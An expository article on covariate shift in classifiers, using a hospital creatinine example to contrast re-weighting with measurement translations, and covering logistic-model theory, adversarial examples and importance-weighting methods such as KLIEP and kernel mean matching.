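# Covariate shift: how classifiers respond when input distributions are translated or re-weighted

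## What covariate shift is, and two ways an input distribution can move

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a predictive model's inputs between the data it was built on and the data it is later used on. "Covariate" is the statistical word for an input variable. In the strict sense of the term, only the distribution of inputs changes, while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. Many writers use the term more loosely, which obscures a difference that matters in practice.

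Suppose hospital A fits a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital from age and blood creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Hospital B adopts the model unchanged, but its creatinine readings are higher than A's. Whether B can trust the predictions depends on why its readings are higher. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues studied a real model of this kind, with 91 inputs and data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found shifts between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and after one hospital changed how often it ran certain laboratory tests.

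The model was trained on the distribution at A, called the source, and the distribution at B is the target. A site is any place, device or organisation whose data have their own distribution. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, count the same hospital at a later date as a new site. A patient's inputs are x, and the label y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient survived. P(x) describes how common each input is, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. A prime marks the target, so P'(x) is the distribution of inputs at B.

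### The logistic classifier and its performance measures

A logistic classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The score w·x + b is the logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of one half, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) built their analysis in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* on this model because clinical researchers use it so widely. For patients of one age, for example, A's logit is 2x − 5, where x is the creatinine reading in mg/dL. A reading of 1.5 gives a logit of −2 and a risk of 11.9%, and a reading of 1.8 gives a logit of −1.4 and a risk of 19.8%.

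Training usually means choosing w and b to minimise the average log-loss on the source data. The log-loss for one patient is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For a patient with a predicted 11.9% risk of death, the log-loss is 0.13 if they survive and 2.13 if they die, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Accuracy is a cruder measure. It is the share of correct predictions when the model predicts death for every patient whose risk is above a chosen threshold and survival for everyone else.

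AUC, which clinical statisticians call the c-statistic, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% die. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, and it depends on both ranking and calibration.

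These measures can diverge when a model is used in a new setting. AUC depends on who the patients are. If B's patients all resemble one another, they are hard to rank even with a model that gives each the correct risk. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* notes that the c-statistic is directly related to the standard deviation of the logits. So a lower AUC at B doesn't prove that P(y|x) has changed.

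### Strict covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Under strict covariate shift, P'(x) differs from P(x), but P'(y|x) = P(y|x). In the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer risk from a person's recent smoking. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk for someone who smokes as much as before, so a correct model of that risk needs no change.

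In label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, gives the example of a disease that is more common in one population than in another, while the sick have the same temperatures and heart rates in both. Unlike in covariate shift, P(y|x) changes, and by Bayes' rule every patient's odds change by the same factor as the overall odds. If deaths rise from 10% to 20% of patients, that factor is 2.25, and the patient with an 11.9% risk of death now has a 23.3% risk with the same reading.

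P(y|x) can change even when the instrument works perfectly. Choi (2026) makes this argument for cheap air-quality sensors in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*. Even if a sensor responds to a given concentration as it always did, the same reading supports a different prediction once high concentrations become more common.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a US hospital where Covid altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to withdraw the algorithm. Covid presumably also changed who was in the wards, so this was not purely concept shift. Redefining the label has a similar effect. Lasko and colleagues attribute part of a commercial sepsis model's drop in performance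 to a more careful definition of sepsis in the data others used to test it.

Which of these names applies depends on the model's inputs. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a mortality model trained on Covid patients before vaccination, which would overestimate the risk of death afterwards. If vaccination status is not an input, P(y|x) has changed. If it is, arguably only the mix of patients has changed, although the source contains no vaccinated patients to learn from. Similarly, the older patients at hospital B produce strict covariate shift only because age is one of the model's inputs; a model that used creatinine alone would probably face a changed P(y|x).

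The type of shift to expect also depends on causal direction. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, separate tasks where the input causes the label from tasks where the label causes the input. Predicting cancer from smoking is a task of the first kind, so a change in smoking habits does not change P(y|x). When the label is a disease and the inputs are its symptoms, a change in how common the disease is does not change P(x|y), and label shift is the natural model.

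### Older patients, or an analyser that reads high

Suppose B's creatinine readings average 0.3 mg/dL higher than A's. One possible reason is that B's patients are older and more of them have failing kidneys, so their blood actually contains more creatinine. A patient at B with a reading of 1.8 is then in the same position as a patient at A with the same age and reading, and the model's 19.8% is right for both.

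Or B's analyser reads every sample 0.3 too high. The patient with a reading of 1.8 at B would have had 1.5 at A, and the true risk is 11.9%. With δ for the offset,

P'(y|x) = P(y|x − δ)

This is measurement shift. Each input moves but keeps its label, so the risk associated with a given reading changes. B can correct for this by subtracting 0.3 from every reading. If B's patients were actually sicker, the same subtraction would make the model predict a risk of 11.9% for people whose risk is 19.8%. Strict covariate shift can require a different correction. If A's model is too simple to fit the whole range of patients, refitting it with more weight on the records from A that resemble B's patients may improve its predictions for them.

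Measurement shift is strictly a form of concept shift, since P(y|x) changes. It deserves its own name because a single map produces the whole change, and undoing that map restores the old relation. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to hospitals with different scanners or tissue stains, where a model can recover by extracting the same features as before. The paper contrasts this with a collection of office photographs in which "desk chair" covers quite different objects in the source and the target, so correcting the camera would not help.

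Luijken and colleagues write a second measurement of the same quantity as ψ + θx + ε, with a constant offset ψ, a scale factor θ and random noise ε. When θ is 1 and the noise is negligible, the difference is a plain translation, with the same δ = ψ for everyone. Their example of an offset is a blood glucose monitor from a new manufacturer with a different calibration. *CKD classification based on estimated GFR over three years* aligned creatinine values from two American cohorts with those of the Cleveland Clinic by subtracting a constant in each cohort, 0.24 mg/dL in one and 0.11 mg/dL in the other.

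Potassium shows how good the approximation can be. Clotting blood releases potassium, so readings are higher in serum, the fluid left after clotting, than in plasma from the same person. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Establishment of Reference Intervals for Lithium Heparin Plasma Potassium in Adults*, measured both in 296 healthy people and found a median difference of 0.23 mmol/L. Because the 95% limits of agreement ran from −0.15 to 0.61, subtracting 0.23 from each serum reading works well for the group but is only a rough correction for an individual.

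Their hospital had been judging plasma results against a normal range meant for serum. With the new plasma ranges, 16.97% of 36,555 emergency results would change category. The offset can explain only part of that, because the old range came from textbooks and the upper limit for men fell from 5.5 to 4.72, a drop more than three times the size of the offset.

Both kinds of change can occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain tumour model trained on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients, then used with weaker scanners on a population with a different age distribution. They call the change in scanners "acquisition shift" and the change in patients "population shift", and warn that the usual terminology does not distinguish them.

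### Translation and re-weighting

The input distribution P(x) can change in two simple ways. Translation adds the same vector δ to every input, which gives P'(x) = P(x − δ). Re-weighting makes some inputs more common and others rarer without moving them, which gives P'(x) = r(x)P(x), where r(x) is the density ratio.

Sometimes both fit. Let x be a single input with a normal distribution, mean 0 and standard deviation 1, at hospital A, and let B's readings have mean 0.3 and the same spread. Adding 0.3 to every reading turns A's distribution into B's. So does multiplying A's density by

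r(x) = exp(0.3x − 0.045)

This makes a reading of 1 about 1.29 times as common as before, and a reading of −1 about 0.71 times as common. Both routes produce the same curve, so unlabelled readings from B cannot show which one occurred, however many there are. Choi states more generally that, without target outcomes, changes in the inputs generally do not determine the right correction. Choosing the correction for B requires labels from B or outside knowledge, for instance from running the same blood samples through both analysers.

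The two descriptions differ in how they treat labels. Re-weighting naturally describes strict covariate shift, where inputs change in frequency but keep the same relationship to their labels, while translation naturally describes measurement shift, where an input moves but keeps its original label. MIT's *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024), a set of lecture notes, treats the two as separate cases, correcting the first with density-ratio weights and the second with a transport map that matches target points to source points.

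Re-weighting also cannot produce readings in a range where A has no records, whereas translation can. Suppose A's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B's are the same readings with 0.3 added. B's readings are then spread evenly between 0.3 and 1.3, and 30% of them lie above 1, where A has no records to re-weight. If both distributions are normal, the ratio of their densities is always defined, but a sample from A may still have too few records where B has many. For example, if B's mean lies 3 standard deviations above A's, half of B's patients have readings above B's mean, but a sample of 1,000 patients from A would contain about one. Castro and colleagues accordingly restrict learning under population shift to cases where the training data cover the range of the target data.

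Translation can fail where re-weighting works. Suppose A's patients fall into two equal groups, young and old, and B has 20% young and 80% old. No single δ turns A's distribution into B's, but weights of 0.4 on the young and 1.6 on the old do so exactly. A more flexible map could move some of the young patients into the old group, but if they kept their labels, the old group would include patients with the risks of the young.

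### Where the terms come from

Lasko and colleagues trace the problem in medicine to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere. About a decade later, Alvan Feinstein objected to probabilistic diagnosis altogether because the accuracy of clinical observations, the prevalence of disease and even the definitions varied from site to site. These differences are close to what are now called measurement shift, label shift and concept shift.

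Statisticians came to covariate shift through sampling. Storkey credits James Heckman with the first solution, in 1974, to sample selection bias, which arises when a record's chance of entering the sample depends on its outcome. If selection depends only on the inputs, the result is strict covariate shift. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) is usually cited for the name and the idea of weighting training records by the density ratio.

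The 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues uses "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Storkey's chapter in that book distinguishes the two cases of hospital B. He calls a change in the inputs with P(y|x) fixed "simple covariate shift", and a change in the map from a hidden true quantity to the recorded one "domain shift". Clinical statistics makes a similar distinction. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* distinguishes differences in case mix from differences in the effects of predictors, and lists different equipment and assays among the causes of the latter.

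Some papers do not keep this distinction. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classes differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations all as covariate shift, with P(y|x) fixed. *M3BAT* (2024), which uses mobile phone data, does the same with differences in sensor characteristics. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) calls different imaging devices a common cause of covariate shift, and also describes acquisition shift as a change in the mapping from a hidden quantity to the image.

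The loose usage is partly defensible for images. A scan usually carries traces of the machine that made it, so a single function P(y|x) could in principle be right for both scanners, each in its own region of the space of possible images. But the new scanner's images would then lie where the source has few or no records, and re-weighting cannot make up for that lack. A single creatinine value carries no such trace, so a reading of 1.8 looks the same from either analyser, even though it corresponds to a probability of 19.8% from one and 11.9% from the other.

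## Theory: what a translation does to a fixed logistic classifier

If hospital B's analyser reads 0.3 mg/dL high, A's model, whose logit for patients of one age is 2x − 5, gives every patient at B a logit that is 0.6 too high. The same arithmetic holds for any number of inputs. When a translation moves an input from x to x + δ, the logit becomes

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

The extra term w·δ does not depend on x, so it is the same for every patient. The translation therefore has the same effect as changing the intercept from b to b + w·δ, and it multiplies every patient's predicted odds by exp(w·δ). At hospital B that factor is 1.82, which raises a predicted risk of 11.9% to 19.8%.

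Only the component of δ along w changes the predictions. A model with the logit 2x₁ − x₂ gives the same predictions as before if x₁ rises by 0.3 and x₂ by 0.6, because the two contributions cancel. If B knows δ, it can calculate the change in the logit, w·δ, before it sees any outcomes, and correct the model by subtracting that amount from the intercept. If B doesn't know δ but has outcomes for some of its own patients, it can keep A's weights and re-estimate only the intercept.

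Since all logits shift by the same amount, the ranking of patients stays the same, and so does the AUC. Luijken and colleagues simulated this case. They fitted models with one predictor to 2,000 simulated patients and applied them to 2,000 new ones whose readings were all 0.25 too high, repeating this 10,000 times per setting. With equal measurement noise in both samples, the AUC stayed at 0.700, but the intercept needed an average correction of −0.153, which matches a fitted weight of about 0.6 multiplied by the offset of 0.25. Models trained on more precise readings had larger weights, so the same offset required a correction of −0.221. For models trained on noisier readings, the correction was −0.085.

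A stable AUC with a wrong average risk can result from label shift as well as from a measurement offset. Each multiplies every patient's odds by a constant factor and leaves the AUC unchanged, so re-estimating the intercept corrects for both.

### Accuracy with two Gaussian classes

Accuracy depends on how many patients the offset carries across the decision threshold. Suppose that the two classes are equally common, that the logits within each class have normal distributions with the same spread, and that the classifier predicts the positive class whenever the logit is above 0. Measure distances in standard deviations of the logit within a class. The class means then lie at +m and −m, and the translation moves every patient by

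t = w·δ / (standard deviation of w·x within a class)

Under measurement shift each patient keeps their label. The classifier gets a positive case right with probability Φ(m + t) and a negative case right with probability Φ(m − t), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Averaging the two gives

accuracy = ½[Φ(m + t) + Φ(m − t)]

For example, take 100 independent features, each with variance 1 within a class and a mean of 0.2 in the positive class and −0.2 in the negative class. The best classifier gives every feature a weight of 0.4 and has no intercept. Its logits average 8 in the positive class and −8 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 4, so m = 2 and the accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%.

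| Movement of each feature | Added to the logit | t | Accuracy | Error, negative class | Error, positive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.1, in the direction of its weight | 4 | 1 | 92.0% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2, in the direction of its weight | 8 | 2 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1, random signs (typical case) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 97.7% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

Shifting each feature by a tenth of a standard deviation multiplies the negative class's error rate by seven. Overall accuracy reflects only part of this increase because the classifier makes fewer errors on the positive class. With very large shifts, the classifier labels every example positive and accuracy levels off at 50%.

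Translation distorts the predicted probabilities more than it reduces accuracy. Adding 4 to the logit multiplies the odds by 55, so a patient with a true risk of 50% gets a prediction of 98%. Even the random signs, which reduce accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, would typically move that patient's prediction to about 60% or 40%.

### Why small movements add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why tiny changes to an image can make a classifier fail. If each of n features moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the logit changes by εn times the average absolute weight. With many features, this change can be large even though each feature moves by only ε.

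The standard deviation of the logit across patients grows more slowly, with the square root of n, because independent features partly cancel one another. In the worked example, t is therefore ε√n. With 10,000 features of equal weight, shifting each by 0.01 gives t = 1.

The shift of 0.1 is small compared with the spread of each feature, but it is half the 0.2 distance between a class mean and the midpoint. A model that combines many weak signals is vulnerable to small shifts because each signal is also small. The result also depends on the features being independent. If every pair of the 100 features had a correlation of 0.1 within each class, the classifier would start at only 72.8% accuracy, and the same aligned shift would reduce this to 71.9%.

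Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. Changing each pixel's value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%. The error rose this far because the experiment moved 3s towards 7s and 7s towards 3s. A miscalibrated instrument moves both classes the same way, and with two equally common Gaussian classes such a translation could not raise the error nearly this high. In the Gaussian example, the accuracy when each class is moved towards the other is Φ(m − t), which falls to 2.3% at t = 4.

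The farther an input is from the boundary, the farther it must move to change its predicted class. For a boundary through the origin, the distance from an input x is |w·x|/‖w‖. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that in high dimensions this distance is likely to be small compared with the length of x. In the 100-feature example, a typical patient's vector of readings has length about 10, but the average member of a class is only 2 units from the boundary.

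### Random and aligned directions

The aligned shift and the random signs in the table have the same length, 1 standard deviation, but one moves patients ten times as far along w as the other typically does. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, turned this contrast into a theorem. In their model the inputs of class y, which is 1 or −1, are normal with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. On the target, μ becomes αμ + βΔ and σ becomes γσ, where Δ is a random direction in d dimensions. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of Δ,

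|Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) − (α/γ)Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ)√(2 log(2/q)/d)

with probability at least 1 − q. Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy back into a distance from the boundary in standard deviations, so 97.7% becomes 2.

The proof starts from the source accuracy, Φ(w·μ/(‖w‖σ)). The random part of the shift changes the argument of Φ only through the component of Δ along w. One component of a random unit vector in d dimensions is usually about 1/√d in size, which is close to zero when d is large.

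The class means in the theorem are yμ, so the term βΔ moves the two classes in opposite directions, whereas a common translation moves both the same way. The argument about the component along w also applies to a common translation. In the 100-feature example, a common translation of length 1 in a random direction has |t| below 0.27 with probability at least 95%, and at t = 0.27 the accuracy is still 97.3%.

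The relationship depends on the direction of Δ being independent of the classifier. In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, pointing Δ against the weights of one chosen classifier broke the relationship with a vector only 3% of the permitted length. Training on random noise also gives little protection against aligned shifts. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network on images with each pixel randomly increased or decreased, and it still misclassified 86.2% of images altered in the aligned direction, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training.

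Shifts caused by instruments have systematic directions. A scanner that brightens every pixel by the same amount c adds c times the sum of the weights to the logit. If the positive and negative weights balance, the logit barely changes. In the worked example all the weights have the same sign, so uniform brightening is the worst translation of its length. A single faulty instrument does little damage in that example, because an error of a full standard deviation in one of the 100 features gives only t = 0.1 (the table's last row). The same error could be serious in a model that depends mostly on that feature.

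### Log-loss changes slowly at first

Average log-loss changes less under a small offset than individual predictions do. For a patient with logit η, label y and predicted probability p, the log-loss is log(1 + exp(η)) − yη. Its slope with respect to η is p − y, and its curvature is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼.

Measurement shift adds s = w·δ to every η and leaves every y as it was. At s = 0 the slope of the average log-loss is the mean of p − y, the average predicted risk minus the observed rate. Fitting the intercept without a penalty makes this difference zero on the training data, since otherwise a slightly different intercept would give a lower loss. With no slope, only the curvature remains, and

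increase in average log-loss ≤ (w·δ)²/8

This holds even if the logistic model is wrong or the weights are penalized. It may not hold if the intercept is penalized, because the mean of p − y is then generally not zero. The slope is only approximately zero on new patients from the source.

At hospital B, the offset of 0.6 can raise the average log-loss by at most 0.045. For patients whose true risk is 11.9%, the average log-loss rises from 0.365 to 0.387, or about 6%, even though each patient's predicted risk rises by two thirds. The Brier score is similarly insensitive when a model starts out well calibrated. In the equal-noise simulation by Luijken and colleagues, it went from 0.218 to 0.219.

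The bound can be very loose for large shifts. The aligned shift of 0.1 per feature adds 4 to the logit, so the bound on the increase in log-loss is 2, but the log-loss rises only from about 0.06 to 0.22. The increase is small because most patients in that example have predictions so close to 0 or 1 that the curvature of the loss is tiny.

By contrast, individual probabilities and each class's error rate change in proportion to the offset when it is small. The probabilities change by about p(1 − p)·w·δ. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) derives the general rule that when a score shifts past a fixed threshold, the share of positive predictions changes by the probability mass between the threshold and a point one shift below it. In the worked example, applying this rule to each class separately shows that t = 0.1 raises one class's error rate by about half a percentage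 point and lowers the other's by about the same amount.

These two changes cancel to first order in overall accuracy because the threshold sits where the two classes are equally dense. They do not cancel for a hospital that acts on any risk above 10%. At that threshold in the worked example, a shift of t = 0.1 lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.05, while a shift in the opposite direction would raise it. A monitoring system that tracks only average log-loss, or accuracy at the best threshold, could therefore miss an offset that has already changed who receives treatment.

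### When the relation between input and label stays fixed

Under strict covariate shift, a correct model does not need to be changed, but its measured performance can still get worse, even by more than under a measurement error. Suppose all patients at A have a reading of 1.5 and the classifier predicts death when the risk is above 50%.

| Hospital | Predicted risk | True risk | Accuracy | Average log-loss |
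|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.9% | 11.9% | 88.1% | 0.37 |
| B, analyser reads 0.3 high | 19.8% | 11.9% | 88.1% | 0.39 |
| B, blood contains 0.3 more creatinine | 19.8% | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0.50 |

Accuracy and log-loss are both worse in the last row, even though every predicted risk there is correct, because outcomes are harder to predict for patients whose risks are nearer to 50%. In each row, comparing the predicted risk with the true risk shows whether the predictions are right.

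In the 100-feature example, moving every input by 0.1 lowers accuracy to 92.0% if patients keep their labels (the measurement case), and subtracting 4 from the intercept restores it to 97.7%. Under strict covariate shift, where the labels follow the original P(y|x) at the new positions, the same move lowers accuracy to 95.7%, and no classifier could do better.

A shift can also raise accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained models for tabular data, expresses the change in a fixed classifier's accuracy through the density ratio in the region where the classifier makes mistakes. Accuracy falls if the shift makes inputs in that region more common and rises if it makes them rarer. Two shifts can therefore have opposite effects even when they have the same total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one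 event. This distance limits how much accuracy can change but doesn't determine the direction, and the paper finds that the actual change is rarely close to the limit on benchmark data.

Calibration is more stable. Van Amsterdam (2024) proves in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated if only P(x) changes and the target contains no inputs outside the source's range. This is because if the prediction equals the true risk at every x in the source, changing how often each x occurs creates no errors. The AUC can rise or fall, and it rises when fewer patients have risks near 50%.

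As a partial test, van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. If the theory is right, prognostic models, whose inputs are usually causes of the outcome, should have less stable AUCs than diagnostic models. The variance of their relative change in AUC was about eight times as large. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data contained no calibration measures, so van Amsterdam could not test the prediction about calibration.

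Real models come from finite samples and are never exactly right. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, asked whether a model that has the correct form, but estimated weights, should adapt to the target. They proved that ordinary maximum likelihood on the source data, which for logistic regression means minimising the average log-loss, is already the best possible method up to a constant factor, given enough records. With n source records its excess log-loss on the target is of the order of

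Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of source and target. The inverse of I_S describes how uncertain the fitted weights are, and I_T how much that uncertainty matters for the target's inputs.

Ge and colleagues give a logistic example in which the source inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and the target is the same sphere moved a distance r at right angles to the true weights. This translation changes no true logit, so strict covariate shift and measurement shift coincide. A classifier with the true weights would be unaffected. Fitted weights are not exactly at right angles to the translation, and their excess log-loss grows in proportion to d + r², apart from a logarithmic factor. With 100 features, r has to reach about 10 before it contributes as much to this loss as the number of features does. The guarantee also requires a sample of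 the order of d⁴(1 + r⁶), which for 100 features is more than 100 million records, though Ge and colleagues note that this requirement may be stricter than necessary.

### Misspecification and extrapolation

A straight line can fit a curve well over a short range and badly beyond it. Suppose the true logit is x² and the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line with the smallest mean squared error is x − 1/6, which is within 1/6 of the true logit throughout the source range. If the target inputs lie between 1 and 2, the error grows to more than 2 at the upper end, where the line gives a probability of 86% and the true value is 98%. P(y|x) has not changed, but the line fit the source data well enough that there was no reason to prefer a curve.

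This error varies with x, unlike the constant offset of a measurement shift, so re-estimating the intercept removes only its average. It also limits van Amsterdam's result, because a model miscalibrated in part of the source range will look worse once patients in that part become common.

In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) argue that a complicated model can be safer to move to a new population than a simple one. In their simulation, age influenced both two measured features and the chance of disease, and the target patients were older than those in the source. A linear classifier fitted the younger majority and did badly on the target, while a flexible one followed the curved boundary and still worked on the target.

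A similar pattern appeared when predicting whether participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, smoked. The training sets had 90,000 people and the test sets 9,000, sometimes with a different age distribution. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, beat the linear model with and without the age shift, though both did worse with it. Giving more weight to training records that resembled the target helped the linear model, whose form was wrong, but made gradient boosting worse. This result fits the theory of Ge and colleagues, who show that when a model is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood can settle on the wrong parameters for the target however much data it has, while the weighted version finds the best ones available.

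Flexibility helped here because the source still contained some older people. Where the source has no records, a flexible model cannot learn the curve and may extrapolate as badly as a linear one, or worse.

### Covariate shift chosen by an adversary

If the worst shifts move inputs to where a model is weak, an adversary who knows the model could choose them deliberately. Liang (2022), in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts*, worked out where this adversary would move the inputs when P(y|x) stays fixed. Each input moves in small steps in the direction that most increases the model's expected loss, and its label then follows P(y|x) at the new position. In the experiment with 3s and 7s, by contrast, each image kept its label.

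In Liang's setting, the source inputs cover only some directions of the input space, so the model has learned only the part of the true weights θ* that lies in those directions. For linear regression with squared loss, the inputs under the attack align exponentially fast with the missing part of θ*. Given enough data from the shifted distribution, a single well-chosen training step then recovers θ*.

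With logistic classification, the inputs end up in a direction at right angles to θ*. After Liang rescales them to unit length, their true logits approach 0, so the two labels become nearly equally likely. Further gradient steps on such data bring the model no closer to θ* along the direction of θ*. The inputs also align more slowly, with an error that shrinks roughly like (log T)²/T² after T steps.

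Even when the model is correct, the adversary can increase the expected logistic loss by moving the inputs, but not the expected squared loss. Under squared loss, a correct model's expected loss equals the noise variance everywhere. A correct logistic model has a higher expected loss near the decision boundary, where outcomes are uncertain, so the adversary moves inputs towards the boundary.

The coin flips depend on rescaling the inputs. In the proof, the unscaled inputs keep growing. For those that start on the positive side, the model's logit rises without limit while the true logit slowly falls towards minus infinity, so the model becomes confidently wrong about them. The theorem also assumes small steps, suitable starting points, and that the learned and missing parts of θ* are orthogonal. In a simulation with 200 features, where the source covered 100 directions, the regression inputs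 had lined up after about 40 steps and the classification inputs after about 175.

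## Theory: re-weighting the training data to match a new population

When a model has the wrong form, the parameters that best fit hospital A's patients may not best fit hospital B's. B often has many patient readings but few recorded outcomes. Importance weighting uses these unlabelled readings to decide how much each of A's labelled records should count. Each record is weighted by the density ratio r(x) = P'(x)/P(x), where P' is the distribution of readings at B and P is the distribution at A, so kinds of patient that are more common at B than at A count for more.

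### The importance-weighting identity

Let ℓ(x, y) be a model's loss on one patient, for example the log-loss. Write E_S for an average over the source and E_T for an average over the target. Multiplying and dividing by the source probability of each patient, P(x)P(y|x), turns the target average into a source average:

E_T[ℓ(x, y)] = E_S[ (P'(x)/P(x)) · (P'(y|x)/P(y|x)) · ℓ(x, y) ]

So far this is only algebra. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, mark the point where strict covariate shift comes in: it makes P'(y|x) equal to P(y|x), so the second fraction is 1 and

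E_T[ℓ(x, y)] = E_S[ r(x) ℓ(x, y) ]

The other assumption comes from the first fraction, which divides by P(x) and so makes sense only if A has some patients wherever B has them. In the earlier example, where 30% of B's evenly spread readings lie outside A's range, the weights average 0.7 over A's records instead of 1. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) points out that with no overlap at all, the task is impossible even for someone who knows both densities exactly, because the source contains no information about the labels in the target's range.

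In the earlier example, the share of old patients rises from half to 80%, so the weights are 0.4 for the young and 1.6 for the old. If a model misclassifies 10% of the young and 20% of the old, its error rate on the source population is 15%. The weighted average, ½(0.4 × 10% + 1.6 × 20%), gives 18%, which is the correct error rate for the target population.

The identity holds for any fixed model, so B can use it to estimate how well A's model will do on B's patients before B has outcomes of its own. To train a new model, A minimises the sum of r(x)ℓ(x, y) over its records instead of the sum of ℓ(x, y). A similar argument works under label shift if we factor the joint distribution as P(y)P(x|y). P(x|y) then cancels, and each record gets the weight P'(y)/P(y).

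### Estimating the density ratio

In practice r(x) is unknown, but estimating it takes only inputs, not labels. Feng and Tian list the usual objections to the obvious approach of estimating the two densities and dividing. A small error in the denominator can become a large error in the ratio, and the ratio may be much simpler than either density. For example, if only one of 100 independent features has shifted, the ratio depends on that feature alone, while each density depends on all 100.

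A common alternative is to train a classifier that separates source records from target records. Suppose there are n_S of the first and n_T of the second, and let q(x) be the probability that a record with input x, drawn from the pooled data, comes from the target. By Bayes' rule the odds q(x)/(1 − q(x)) equal r(x) multiplied by n_T/n_S. The procedure is:

1. Pool the inputs from both sites, leave out the outcomes, and mark each record as source (0) or target (1).
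2. Fit a logistic model to these marks, which gives an estimate of q(x) for every record.
3. Give each source record the weight (n_S/n_T) · q(x)/(1 − q(x)).
4. Check that the weights average about 1 over the source records, and calculate the effective sample size.
5. Refit the outcome model on the source records, multiplying each record's log-loss by its weight.

With equal numbers from each site, a source record with q(x) = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. If the inputs at both sites are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, the logarithm of r(x) is linear in x, so an ordinary logistic model has the right form. If B's readings have the same mean as A's but twice the spread, a model with only linear terms gives every record a weight near 1, so it needs squared terms as well. A very flexible classifier may separate the two samples perfectly, in which case it gives all source records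 weights near zero, including those that resemble B's patients.

*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) proposed KLIEP, which estimates the ratio r(x) directly. KLIEP models r(x) as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target records, each with a non-negative height. It chooses the heights that maximise the average of log r(x) over the target records, subject to the weights averaging 1 over the source records. Without that constraint, raising every weight would always improve the score. The solution minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the true target density and the re-weighted source density. Cross-validation on the target inputs, which are often plentiful, can set the width of the bumps.

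Kernel mean matching looks for weights that make averages over the source agree with averages over the target. Matching only the mean of x would leave many possible weightings, so the method uses a kernel K(x, x'), a measure of similarity between two inputs, that implicitly matches a very large set of functions at once. Feng and Tian write it as the minimisation of

(1/n_S²) Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/n_S) Σᵢ wᵢκᵢ

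where κᵢ is the average similarity of source record i to the target records. The second term favours source records that resemble the target, and the first discourages piling weight on records that resemble one another. Each weight must lie between 0 and a ceiling, and the average must be close to 1. Because the method produces weights only at the source records, and no function that extends to new ones, Sugiyama and colleagues note that users cannot choose the kernel width by ordinary cross-validation.

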